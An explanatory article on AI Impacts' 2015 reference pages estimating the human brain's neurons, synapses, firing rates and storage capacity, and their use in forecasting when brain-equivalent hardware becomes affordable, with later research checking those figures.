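# AI Impacts' 2015 reference pages on the scale of the human brain

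## Why AI Impacts estimated the size of the brain in 2015

AI Impacts is a small research project that tries to forecast how artificial intelligence will develop and what will follow from it. Between April and July 2015 it published a handful of short reference pages estimating how many neurons and synapses the human brain has, how often its neurons fire and how much information it stores. The estimates were meant to help forecast when a machine will cost less than a person doing the same work. If a machine needs roughly as much computing power as a brain to do what a person does, forecasters can work out that date from the brain's computing power and how fast hardware is getting cheaper.

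By its own account, AI Impacts began in 2014, when Katja Grace and Paul Christiano were testing structured arguments as a way to rank philanthropic causes. They turned to the risks of AI after finding how little research or documentation existed on the subject, and they replaced the structured arguments, which had proved fragile, with a looser "knowledge web" of linked pages. A donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, then paid for a better website. MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) introduced Grace as a part-time MIRI researcher and Christiano as a frequent collaborator. Funding remained limited. In July, Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) announced grants of $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, which together would fund one part-time researcher until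 September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website.

A project of that size could collect and compare other people's neuron counts, but could not make its own. In the launch post of 9 January on *The AI Impacts Blog*, Grace (2015) described the site as a brief "encyclopedia of semi-original AI forecasting research", named Christiano and herself as its authors, and promised to revise the pages as new investigations and debates came in. Her examples of things one could estimate already included the hardware represented by the human brain.

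A typical page opens with its estimate in a sentence or two, followed by the reasoning under the heading "Support" and a set of notes, many of which quote the passages the numbers came from. The page on neurons and synapses, AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015), begins with about 10¹¹ neurons and 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and its notes quote a neurology journal, a neuroscientist's table of textbook figures and Wikipedia. The writers acknowledged that their figure for synapses in the outer brain comes from "stereologic studies that we have not investigated" (stereology is counting structures in samples of tissue and scaling up). Readers can easily check the pages against their sources, but an error in a source could carry over into an estimate.

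### The basic terms

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends electrical signals to other cells. The units of an artificial neural network are also called neurons but have little else in common with them. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine (2025) that real neurons are living cells, with DNA and organelles. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, along a fibre called the axon. Its firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, in hertz (Hz). At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, one passes a signal to the other. Synapses can change strength with experience, which the Queensland Brain Institute's *10 amazing facts about the brain* compares to changing the volume of a conversation. Estimates of the brain's memory usually start from synapses for this reason.

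The estimates repeatedly refer to two regions, the neocortex and the cerebellum. By the figures AI Impacts collected, the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, fills about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy, but holds a minority of its neurons. Most neurons are in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the head, where they are tiny and have only a handful of synapses each. Counting neurons can therefore give quite a different idea of where the brain does its work than counting synapses.

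The usual measure of a computer's performance is FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication on numbers that may have a fractional part.

### Why the date of brain-sized hardware matters

Grace (2015) set out the problem in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, a blog post dated 4 April, six days before the first brain page appeared. She described two extremes. In one, the brain uses easy algorithmic ideas, and human-level AI arrives about as soon as somebody gathers enough hardware and experiments a little with brain-like software. In the other, the brain has large algorithmic secrets, and replacing them with brute force would take unimaginable warehouses of machines. She thought most possibilities lie somewhere in between, and she saw no consensus on how much hardware matters.

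The argument does not require deciding whether hardware or software is the main obstacle to human-level AI. Suppose a forecaster gives some weight to each possibility. If hardware matters a great deal, human-level AI should arrive close to the date of human-level hardware, AI Impacts' term for hardware that matches the brain on some measure at no more than the cost of a human worker. If software is the obstacle, neither that date nor any other is especially likely. Taken together, these possibilities make the arrival of human-level hardware, in Grace's words, "a disproportionately likely time" for human-level AI to arrive.

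This reasoning holds, but only for the computing needed to run a finished program. Finding the program, by training or by trial and error, may take far more computing than running it, and in her first picture Grace allows for only "a bit" of trying. In a note, she also set aside the question of how far the brain resembles a computer, and chose to see first what followed if it did.

### Three estimates and their prices

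AI Impacts had just finished collecting hardware prices, and Grace combined them with estimates of the brain's computation that others had already made. Her unit was the FLOPS-hour, an hour's use of hardware that performs one floating-point operation per second, at a cost of about 10⁻¹³ dollars. (The post also gives a purchase price of $3 per billion FLOPS. Spread over three years of continuous running, that comes to nearly the same figure.)

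The lowest estimate came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who scaled up from the computing a machine needs to do the work of the retina. He estimated the brain at 100 million MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Because instructions differ from floating-point operations, Grace converted the figure using a rule fitted to real computers, MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89, where an MFLOPS is a million FLOPS. The result is 3.0 × 10¹³ FLOPS, at a cost of $3 an hour. The conversion is rough, but hardware was getting ten times cheaper about every four years, so a tenfold mistake would shift the date by only about four years.

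Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would suffice for "functional emulation of human intelligence". Grace treated each calculation as one floating-point operation and estimated a cost of $1,000 an hour.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asked what it would take to simulate a particular brain. Their answer depended on how much detail the simulation needed. Grace used the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop had thought most plausible. The coarsest represents the brain as a network of spiking neurons. The next includes the electrical behaviour within each cell, and the finest adds the cell's chemistry.

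| Estimate | FLOPS | Price per hour in 2015 | Year the price reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The last column follows from the four-year rule, taking $100 an hour as a well-paid human's wage. Sandberg and Bostrom had also forecast when $1 million would buy enough hardware for each of the three levels. They got 2019, 2033 and 2044 from the price trend of supercomputers, and 2042, 2068 and 2087 from that of ordinary computers. Grace's date for each level falls between their two.

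Grace disagreed with Moravec about what counts as affordable. Moravec thought that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which on his graph happened around 2020. Grace replied that a $1,000 brain lasting a few years and working a 40-hour week costs $0.16 an hour and can earn several hundred times as much, so people should start buying such machines long before the price falls that far. She set the limit at about $1 million, which is what a computer would be worth if it replaced a $50-an-hour worker for three years. That figure assumes the machine works day and night. At the 40 hours a week of her other calculation, it would be worth about $310,000, a price the trend reaches two years later, but one that still makes Moravec's $1,000 threshold far too strict.

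All these dates also depend on the trend continuing. Moravec had written in 2009 that costs had been falling more slowly since 1990, and he lengthened his forecast accordingly, while Grace knew of no evidence that the fall in computing prices had slowed. As of July, however, the price of cheap storage had hardly fallen since 2011, after decades of dropping tenfold about every 4.6 years, according to the project's own listing, AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*.

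### The haze

The cost estimates range from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour, a factor of about 300 billion. If costs fall tenfold every four years, that range corresponds to a spread of 46 years, which Grace called a "half-century long haze". The world had already entered this period by 2015, when one of her five dates had passed and another was close. AI Impacts later summarised the costs on a separate page, where the range was almost the same, from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour.

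Grace wanted to reduce uncertainty about when human-level hardware arrives for two reasons. First, people might act differently if they knew that the chance of human-level AI was substantially higher in the next ten years than if they knew that the hardware was forty years away. Second, if the world passed human-level hardware uneventfully, people could rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important and begin to doubt that it is even fairly important. Information about when the hardware arrives can therefore move AI forecasts in either direction. Learning that it is coming sooner than expected shortens the expected wait for human-level AI, but learning that it arrived some time ago without leading to such AI lengthens it.

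The absence of a predicted event is informative only if we know the predicted date has passed. On Moravec's figure, it passed in 2009. Grace observed that a robot revolution should already have been under way if his estimate, her conversion and the prices were all right, and hardware mattered much more than software. There was no revolution, so at least one of these four assumptions was wrong, but the prices gave no way to tell which. Someone who believed that hardware mattered most could switch to Kurzweil's estimate and wait until 2019, then switch to the next estimate.

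Better counts of the brain's parts could only partly narrow this range. Sandberg and Bostrom's three estimates span seven of its eleven and a half orders of magnitude, and they differ because it is unclear how much of what happens inside a neuron a simulation must reproduce. Counting neurons more exactly would not show which details of the brain matter.

### An estimate from a different direction

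In April, Grace had wished for "a few relatively independent estimates" and said that AI Impacts hoped to add at least one. AI Impacts explained its reasoning a month later in *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015). Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom had all estimated how much the brain computes, but AI Impacts thought this was hard to measure because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations, and so what should count as one operation. Communication seemed easier to measure, since spikes seem to carry most of the brain's long-distance traffic and their number can be estimated. AI Impacts therefore chose traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer follows links in a large graph. The brain cannot run the benchmark, but AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* describes the brain as already a graph of neurons with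 signals crossing its edges.

AI Impacts estimated the brain's TEPS by multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate, and it published the reference pages roughly in the order this calculation required. *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (AI Impacts, 2015), published on 10 April, uses the neocortex's energy consumption to estimate how often its neurons can spike. *Neuron firing rates in humans* (AI Impacts, 2015) followed on 14 April and extended the estimate to the whole brain. The page on neurons and synapses is dated 16 April, and the TEPS page, which did the multiplication, is dated 6 May. On 23 July, AI Impacts (2015) used the synapse count again to check common estimates of how much information the brain stores.

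The new estimate was only partly independent. It did not require defining an operation, but like the coarsest of Sandberg and Bostrom's models, it assumed that what matters in a brain is which neurons signal to which others, and how often.

### The pages today

The storage page is marked as last updated on 9 November 2020 and the other four on 10 December 2020. The updates added no newer science to the page on neurons and synapses, where every dated source is from 2015 or earlier and the Wikipedia article it disputes is the version of 13 April 2015. An undated copy of AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* on the project's older site has the same figures.

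AI Impacts' *December 2022 updates and fundraising* (2022) announced that a wiki would replace the old pages, which had always worked "something like a wiki", and by early 2023 the project had moved all its research pages there (AI Impacts, 2023). The move did not lead to steady revision. In April 2026 the latest edit in the wiki's feed of changes was from 30 May 2024, and it changed only a list of places that had cited the project. The blog has slowed too. As of May 2026 its newest post was from October 2025, and the one before that was from December 2024.

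AI Impacts, now housed at MIRI, lists Grace as its only researcher, along with two people in support roles and eighteen past contributors, including Christiano. Its best-known later work is its surveys of expert opinion, especially *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which gathered predictions from 2,778 researchers in 2023. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) covers the brain's computing power at much greater length. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, one of the funders of AI Impacts.

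## Neurons, synapses and the storage estimate built on them

### Counting neurons

AI Impacts based its figure of about 100 billion neurons on a cell count that Azevedo and colleagues published in 2009. For the cerebral cortex, which in humans is nearly all neocortex, it used textbook figures of 10 to 20 billion that the neuroscientist Eric Chudler had compiled.

The figure of 100 billion neurons predates any count of a whole brain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reports that published estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, then settled at 100 billion around 1991, although no clear study supported that figure. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes an informal survey of senior neuroscientists two years earlier. Most thought the number was already known, but none could name an original source for it.

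Neurons are hard to count because they are packed far more densely in some parts of the brain than in others. Stereology, which scales up from small samples, works best where cells are spread fairly evenly. Azevedo's team instead used the isotropic fractionator, which turns brain tissue into a liquid that can be mixed evenly. The researchers cut the brain into its main parts and grind each part in detergent, which dissolves the cells' membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. They stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly distributed, stain them all blue and count a small sample under a microscope. Then they add a red antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons. The share of nuclei that turn red gives the share of cells that are neurons. A few kinds of neuron lack NeuN, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which applied the method to carnivores,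 treats them as too few to affect the totals.

The brains of four men aged 50 to 71 gave an average of 86 billion neurons, including 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Specialists in the rival method broadly accept this result. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* concludes that the fractionator can give reliable totals and that the team's numbers outside the cerebellum are within the normal range.

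Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, accepted the method too, but objected to estimating a figure for all humans from four brains. Their counts ranged from 79 to 95 billion neurons, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average man. Roberto Lent's group had meanwhile used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and found between 62 and 72 billion neurons, with an average of 67 billion, so all five counts were below the lowest of the four.

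Goriely looked for an explanation and found none convincing. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams compared with 1,509 for the men's, and scaling their neuron counts up in proportion would raise the women's average to 79 billion. But among the five women, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons and the second-heaviest had the fewest. Age might play a part, although researchers now think normal ageing removes few cortical neurons. The two laboratories may also have made different systematic errors.

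Lent (2025) defended the estimate in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, stressed the difficulty of research on post-mortem human brains, and advised caution in using such numbers. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), Christopher von Bartheld, another specialist in cell counting, conceded that it would be absurd to say that every brain has exactly 86 billion neurons but still thought approximate ranges were worth having.

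AI Impacts reported the 2009 study as finding 0.6–1 × 10¹¹ neurons. That range is wider than the spread of the four men's brains, but it happens to fit all nine brains well. AI Impacts' rounded figure of 10¹¹ is 16% above the men's average and about 50% above the women's. Neither error affects the later estimates, because AI Impacts calculated the number of synapses from the neocortex alone.

### Glial cells

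The brain's other main cells are glia, which surround and support neurons. Textbooks long gave a ratio of ten glia to every neuron. AI Impacts found no research supporting this ratio and estimated that there are about 10¹¹ glia, the same as for neurons. A 2016 review by von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells*, agreed. It found that studies of brain tissue had always pointed to a ratio of about one to one, with 40 to 130 billion glia.

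The old ratio of ten glia per neuron could hardly have been right. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, the grey matter of the cortex has fewer than two glia per neuron, and the cerebellum has at least 25 neurons per glial cell. For the whole brain to average ten glia per neuron, nearly a trillion glia would have to fit into the remaining structures, which make up less than a tenth of its mass.

AI Impacts left glia out of its estimates mainly because they are slow. When researchers prodded glia in a rat's retina, waves of calcium spread through the cells at about 14 micrometres per second, which AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling* estimates is about a million times slower than a spike. As weaker evidence, AI Impacts added that most of the brain's energy goes into the electrical activity of neurons, and that glia would probably use a larger share if they did most of the computing. Slowness is a good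 reason to ignore glia when counting operations per second, but a weaker one when estimating memory, since a slow cell can hold information as long as a fast one.

### From the neocortex to the whole brain

Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. AI Impacts started from a 2005 *Neurology* article by Drachman, which gives the neocortex about 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each. Multiplying the two gives 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Drachman took the figures from stereological work by Pakkenberg and colleagues. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* quotes their total as about 1.5 × 10¹⁴.

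While checking this source, AI Impacts noticed a probable mistake in Wikipedia, which cited the same article but gave a figure of 7,000 synapses for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, or 7 × 10¹⁴ in total. Drachman's sentence, which BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* also quotes, is about neocortical neurons only. Wikipedia had apparently applied the neocortical average to five times as many cells, most of them tiny cerebellar neurons with very few synapses. The resulting total was also above the range of 1–5 × 10¹⁴ that the same Wikipedia passage gave for adults.

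To estimate the number of synapses in the whole brain from the number in the neocortex, AI Impacts needed to know what share the neocortex holds. It knew of no convincing measurements of synapse density in the rest of the brain, so it used volume and energy use as proxies. The neocortex has about 80% of the brain's synapses if they are distributed in proportion to volume, and about 44% if they are distributed in proportion to energy use.

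- By volume: 1.4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses
- By energy: 1.4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 0.44 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses

The arithmetic is correct, but the range covers only the uncertainty about the neocortex's share, not the uncertainty in the starting figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁴. One textbook in Chudler's compilation gives the cerebral cortex 60 trillion synapses, and another gives it 240 trillion because it assumes twice as many neurons and twice as many synapses per neuron. Scaling those two figures in the same way would produce a range of roughly 0.75–5.5 × 10¹⁴.

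Estimates in other sources vary even more. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collected published estimates of 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. The highest comes from a study of small samples of cortex that averaged nearly 30,000. At that average, 20 billion neurons would give the cortex alone about 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Estimates of the number of cortical neurons also vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, so Drachman's 20 billion is near the top of the range. If Pakkenberg's team measured the total number of synapses directly, a lower neuron count would mean more synapses per neuron, not fewer synapses overall.

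The scaling itself also seems to go too far. The range of 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ implies that 0.4 to 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses are outside the neocortex, where Azevedo's team found about 70 billion neurons. Those neurons would need an average of 570 to 2,600 synapses each, but 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, and most of those have only a handful. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells can have up to 200,000 each, but even at that maximum, 200 million of them would be needed to reach 0.4 × 10¹⁴. The billion or so neurons outside both regions would add only about 7 × 10¹² synapses at the neocortical average. Unless Purkinje cells are very numerous, the whole brain probably doesn't have many more synapses than the neocortex, and the estimate based on energy is much too high.

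AI Impacts' figure of "around 1,000 synapses" for the average neuron does not match its range for total synapses either. Dividing 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 10¹¹ neurons gives 1,800 to 3,200 per neuron. The figure of 1,000 fits the rounder total of 10¹⁴ that AI Impacts mentions before it works out its own.

### A cubic millimetre of cortex

In 2024, researchers at Harvard, Google and elsewhere made a more direct check possible by reconstructing about a cubic millimetre of human cortex from electron-microscope images. They found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. *Of mice and men* gives a density of 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre for human temporal cortex. At that density, the sample would have about 5,800 synapses per neuron, fairly close to Drachman's 7,000.

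The neocortical volume behind the 80% figure is 1,006.5 cubic centimetres, or about a million cubic millimetres. At 150 million synapses per cubic millimetre, the neocortex would have 1.5 × 10¹⁴, almost exactly the starting figure. The match is partly luck, because that volume probably includes white matter, the wiring beneath the cortex, which has few synapses. This also casts doubt on the 80% figure. If half the volume is white matter, the total falls to about 0.75 × 10¹⁴, still within the textbook range. The sample is strong evidence against another number in Drachman's article, a density of "about a trillion synapses per cubic centimeter". That is nearly seven times the density found in the reconstruction, and it would fit Drachman's own total only if the cortex filled 150 cubic centimetres.

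One sample cannot settle the total number of synapses. Jain and Lichtman (2026) point out in *From Pixels to Minds* that human reconstructions on this scale cover only a millionth of a brain. The density of synapses may vary between regions and between people, and a piece of cortex cannot show how many synapses there are in the cerebellum. The work also depends on software to find synapses in the images, and Jain and Lichtman describe such software as very accurate but not yet perfect.

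### From synapses to terabytes

AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* (July 2015) follows the common assumption that each synapse stores about one byte, or eight bits. With 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, this gives 180–320 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), but the page opens with a different estimate, 10–100 terabytes.

That range came from a Slate article by Forrest Wickman, which Never Yet Melted's *How Many Megabytes of Data Can the Human Brain Contain?* (2012) recounts. Wickman wrote that most computational neuroscientists put the brain's capacity between 10 and 100 terabytes, with guesses ranging from 1 terabyte to 2.5 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). To explain the numbers, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each and one byte per synapse, which comes to 100 terabytes.

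AI Impacts had a higher count of synapses but did not use it to correct Wickman's range, because it could not tell from the article whether the experts differed over the number of synapses or over how much each one stores. If they had already used higher counts and assumed less than a byte per synapse, raising their estimates would have been a mistake. The worry was reasonable, but it left AI Impacts with a range that relies on one journalist's summary of expert opinion and excludes the result of its own calculation. By its own synapse count, 10 terabytes would mean that each synapse holds less than half a bit. The choice had little practical effect, because 100 terabytes of storage then cost only about $3,000, according to AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015).

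AI Impacts gave four reasons to distrust the method:

- The true average per synapse may be above or below a byte.
- Other parts of the brain may hold information too.
- Some synapses seem to hold none.
- The states of different synapses seem to be partly linked.

In a comment below the page, a reader explained why one byte per synapse is a strong assumption. A byte can take 256 values, so a synapse that stores one must have 256 states that the brain can tell apart. Two synapses must also store exactly twice as much as one, which fails if the state of one depends on its neighbours.

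### How much one synapse can hold

Four months later, a team led from the Salk Institute in California published *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015), which measured how many states a synapse has. The team used electron microscopy to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. The synapses they measured sit on spines, small knobs on the branches (dendrites) through which a neuron receives signals. A spine's size correlates closely with the strength of its synapse, so the team used size to measure strength.

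In a few places, one axon formed two synapses on the same dendrite, so both synapses had the same history of incoming spikes and of activity in the receiving neuron. If experience sets the strength of synapses precisely, the dendritic spines at the two synapses should be about the same size, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

The team found ten such pairs in the block and added seven from two other animals. The two spines in a pair had almost identical volumes, with a standard deviation that was typically only 8.3% of the mean. When one axon connected to spines on different dendrites, the figure was 39%, no lower than for spines paired at random, so a shared axon alone did not make spines similar.

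The largest spines had 60 times the volume of the smallest. With a variation of 8.3% at every size, Bartol and colleagues calculated that about 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, if an ideal observer has to classify a spine correctly 69% of the time. Choosing one of 26 possibilities takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gave 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the result does not depend much on the threshold. This precision was surprising because a spike that reaches a synapse often fails to release any of the chemical that carries the signal. The team estimated that a synapse receiving one spike per second would have to average over at least 2 to 22 minutes of activity to be so precise, depending on how often release fails.

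A second study from the same group reached a similar figure by a different calculation. According to the Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), Mohammad Samavat and colleagues sorted synapses from rat hippocampus into 24 categories of strength and used information theory to estimate 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse. The upper figure is about the most that 24 categories can encode, since log₂ 24 is 4.6. The agreement gives some support to the method but only weak evidence about brains in general, because the studies share three authors and both used rat hippocampus.

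If human synapses hold as much information as these rat synapses, multiplying the capacity per synapse by AI Impacts' synapse count gives the capacity of the whole brain. For the first study, 4.7 bits per synapse times 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, divided by eight bits per byte, is 106–188 terabytes. The table compares this with the other estimates, which use the same synapse count.

| Estimate | Bits per synapse | Terabytes |
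|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' published range | 0.25–4.4 | 10–100 |
| One byte per synapse | 8 | 180–320 |
| Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 106–188 |
| Samavat and colleagues | 4.1–4.6 | 92–184 |
| Petabyte in press reports | 25–44 | 1,000 |

### Where the petabyte came from

Press reports on the first Salk study gave a much larger number. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* put the brain's capacity at "around a quadrillion bytes", or a petabyte, and Popular Science's *The Human Brain Could Store 10 Times More Memories Than Previously Thought* gave the same figure. R&D World said the research would raise conservative estimates tenfold, to at least a petabyte.

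The tenfold increase was in the number of synapse sizes. Scientists had previously sorted synapses into small, medium and large, and Bartol told the Salk Institute that there were "10 times more discrete sizes of synapses than previously thought". A synapse's storage capacity grows much more slowly than the number of sizes, because each extra bit requires twice as many sizes. Going from three sizes to 26 roughly triples the capacity, from 1.6 bits to 4.7.

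Multiplying 100 terabytes by ten is also wrong because Wickman's calculation had already given each synapse eight bits, more than the 4.7 the Salk team found. Using 4.7 bits would lower that estimate to 59 terabytes. To reach a petabyte at 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain would need 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, more than five times the top of AI Impacts' range.

The figure of 106–188 terabytes is a calculation of what synapses might hold, and nobody has measured what a brain does hold. Bartol said that scientists were "still a long way off" a precise figure for the whole brain and had yet to see whether the pattern held outside the hippocampus. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* explains that counting a synapse's states gives the most information an ideal observer could read from it, while a real network has to retrieve that information through its spikes. The brain is also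 highly redundant, according to *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* on Ralph Merkle's website, so many synapses may add nothing to what a person can remember.

Other considerations raise the estimate. Bartol and colleagues treat 26 sizes as a minimum, and a brain can store information in which neurons it connects as well as in how strongly it connects them. A full record of those connections would be far larger than any of the estimates based on strength. Nowinski calculates that identifying the two neurons and the two contact points at each synapse takes 9 to 14 bytes. For AI Impacts' number of synapses, that would be 1.6 to 4.5 petabytes. Copying a particular brain into a computer would require that record, but most of it need not be memory, since much of the wiring may follow general rules of growth or be interchangeable with other wiring that works equally well.

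## How often neurons fire

AI Impacts' best guess was that the average neuron in the human brain sends 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, far below most of the figures then in circulation. It quoted four such figures: under 1 to about 200 Hz for a "typical" neuron from a neuroscientist's question-and-answer column, 5 to 50 Hz from a website about memory, about 10 Hz from a computational neuroscientist on Quora, and around 100 Hz from MIT Technology Review. These sources cited no references and disagreed widely, so AI Impacts gave them little weight. It relied instead on how much energy the neocortex has available for spikes, and on electrode recordings from cats and monkeys.

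### An energy budget for the neocortex

When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush into the cell and potassium ions flow out. More sodium enters the neurons that receive the signal. Pumps in the cell membranes then have to push the ions back, and they run on ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Anyone who knows how much ATP the neocortex can spend on spikes, and how much one spike costs, can work out how many spikes it can afford. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, made this calculation for the human neocortex:

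1. Brain scans show that the cortex burns about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP molecules per molecule of glucose, a cortex of 475 grams uses 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP a minute.
2. A drug that stops the ion pumps cuts energy use by about half, so the pumps take 1.7 × 10²¹.
3. Ions leak across the membrane even when a cell is silent. Pumping them back, which maintains the cell's resting voltage, takes 1.3 × 10²¹ for all the neurons and glia together.
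4. That leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP a minute for spikes.
5. Each spike costs the pumps 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons.

The average rate is therefore 3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰), or about 0.16 spikes per second, which is roughly one spike every six seconds. Neurons in a monkey performing a task can briefly reach 100 Hz, so Lennie did not think that each neuron fires steadily at the average rate. If a strong signal is ten spikes in a fifth of a second, the same energy lets one neuron in 312 send such a signal at any moment while the rest stay silent.

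Lennie estimated the energy used per spike by scaling up David Attwell and Simon Laughlin's 2001 energy budget for a rodent neuron, making the axons and dendrites 2.5 times as long and giving each neuron 17,500 synapses. On these assumptions, a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's. About half of the energy is used where other neurons receive the signal, and a third along the axon.

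Lennie gives two figures for the energy a spike uses, 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP and 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP, and both are correct. The higher one includes about 0.2 × 10⁹ for releasing and recycling the chemical that carries the signal across the synapse, which the sodium and potassium pumps don't do. Step 4 counts only the pumps' energy, so the lower figure is the right one to divide by. When AI Impacts repeated the calculation, it thought the difference between the figures was a small error. Its main text uses the higher figure and still reports 0.16 Hz, although the division gives 0.14.

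### A small difference between two large numbers

The weak point is Lennie's subtraction of 1.3 from 1.7, because a modest error in either number causes a large error in the difference. If resting cells used a third more energy than Lennie assumed, none would be left for spikes. Lennie acknowledged that the estimate for resting cells is "less firm" than the others and may be too low, because Lennie assumed that membranes leak less than most experiments have found.

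The share of energy that goes to the pumps matters just as much. Published values run from 40% to 60%, and the estimated firing rate differs by a factor of 15 between the two ends of that range. Lennie calculated every row of the table below except the last, which is the cortex's whole energy supply divided by the same energy per spike.

| Change to the inputs | Spikes per second |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
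| Pumps take 40% of the energy, not 50% | 0.02 |
| Pumps take 60% | 0.30 |
| Synapses fail to transmit 20% of the time, not 50% | 0.12 |
| Synapses fail 80% of the time | 0.24 |
| Half as many neurons per cubic millimetre | 0.23 |
| Glucose use at the highest published value | 0.51 |
| Five inputs changed together, all allowing more spikes | 0.94 |
| All energy goes to spikes | 1.4 |

The table hardly supports Lennie's claim that no single source of uncertainty has a large effect, but it does support Lennie's main conclusion, that the cortex has enough energy for very few spikes. On the best estimates, a cortex averaging 1.8 Hz would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and one averaging 13 Hz would use more than the whole body. Even with the five generous inputs, an average of 3.1 Hz would exceed the brain's normal energy supply. The 100 Hz given in MIT Technology Review would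 multiply the cortex's energy use by 79.

AI Impacts was uneasy about the share of energy that goes to spikes, which is only 13% in Lennie's budget. (AI Impacts gives 23% in a note, but that is the spikes' share of the pumps' energy.) Laughlin had put signalling at 80% of the mammalian cortex's energy, and AI Impacts attributed the gap to differences between rodents and humans and to the scaling from one to the other. *The restless brain* reports a similar figure for the whole brain, 60–80%, but warns readers to treat it with caution. At Lennie's full energy use per spike, 60–80% of the cortex's energy would support 0.75 to 1 spike per second. AI Impacts similarly reasoned that even if essentially all the energy went to signalling, Lennie's figure would be too low by only a factor of eight, and it concluded that the average cortical neuron probably doesn't fire much more than once a second.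 That conclusion is much safer than 0.16 Hz because it doesn't depend on the subtraction.

Lennie's glucose figure describes a brain at rest, but accounting for mental activity would change the estimated firing rate little. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) reports an analysis in which a brain busy with a task used 5% more energy than a resting one. Spikes use such a small share of the energy in Lennie's estimate that 5% more energy could support roughly 40% more spikes, but that would only raise the rate from 0.16 Hz to about 0.22 Hz.

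### From the neocortex to the whole brain

To estimate the average firing rate for the whole brain, AI Impacts assumed that a region's energy use is proportional to its volume multiplied by its firing rate. As in the synapse count, it took the neocortex to make up 80% of the brain's volume and use 44% of its energy. If the neocortex fires at 0.16 Hz, the average for the brain is 0.8 × 0.16 ÷ 0.44, or 0.29 Hz. A neocortical rate of 1 Hz gives 1.82 Hz, which AI Impacts treated as a probable upper limit. It called the calculation very rough and said it was not very confident in the results.

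The two percentages describe different things. The 80% comes from measurements that Heinz Stephan and colleagues published in 1981, which give a neocortex of 1,006.5 cubic centimetres in a brain of 1,251.8 cubic centimetres. The 44% comes from Lennie, who used a neocortex volume of 475 cubic centimetres, less than half of Stephan's figure. Lennie noted the discrepancy in the paper's supplement and attributed it to Stephan having measured a single brain by different methods.

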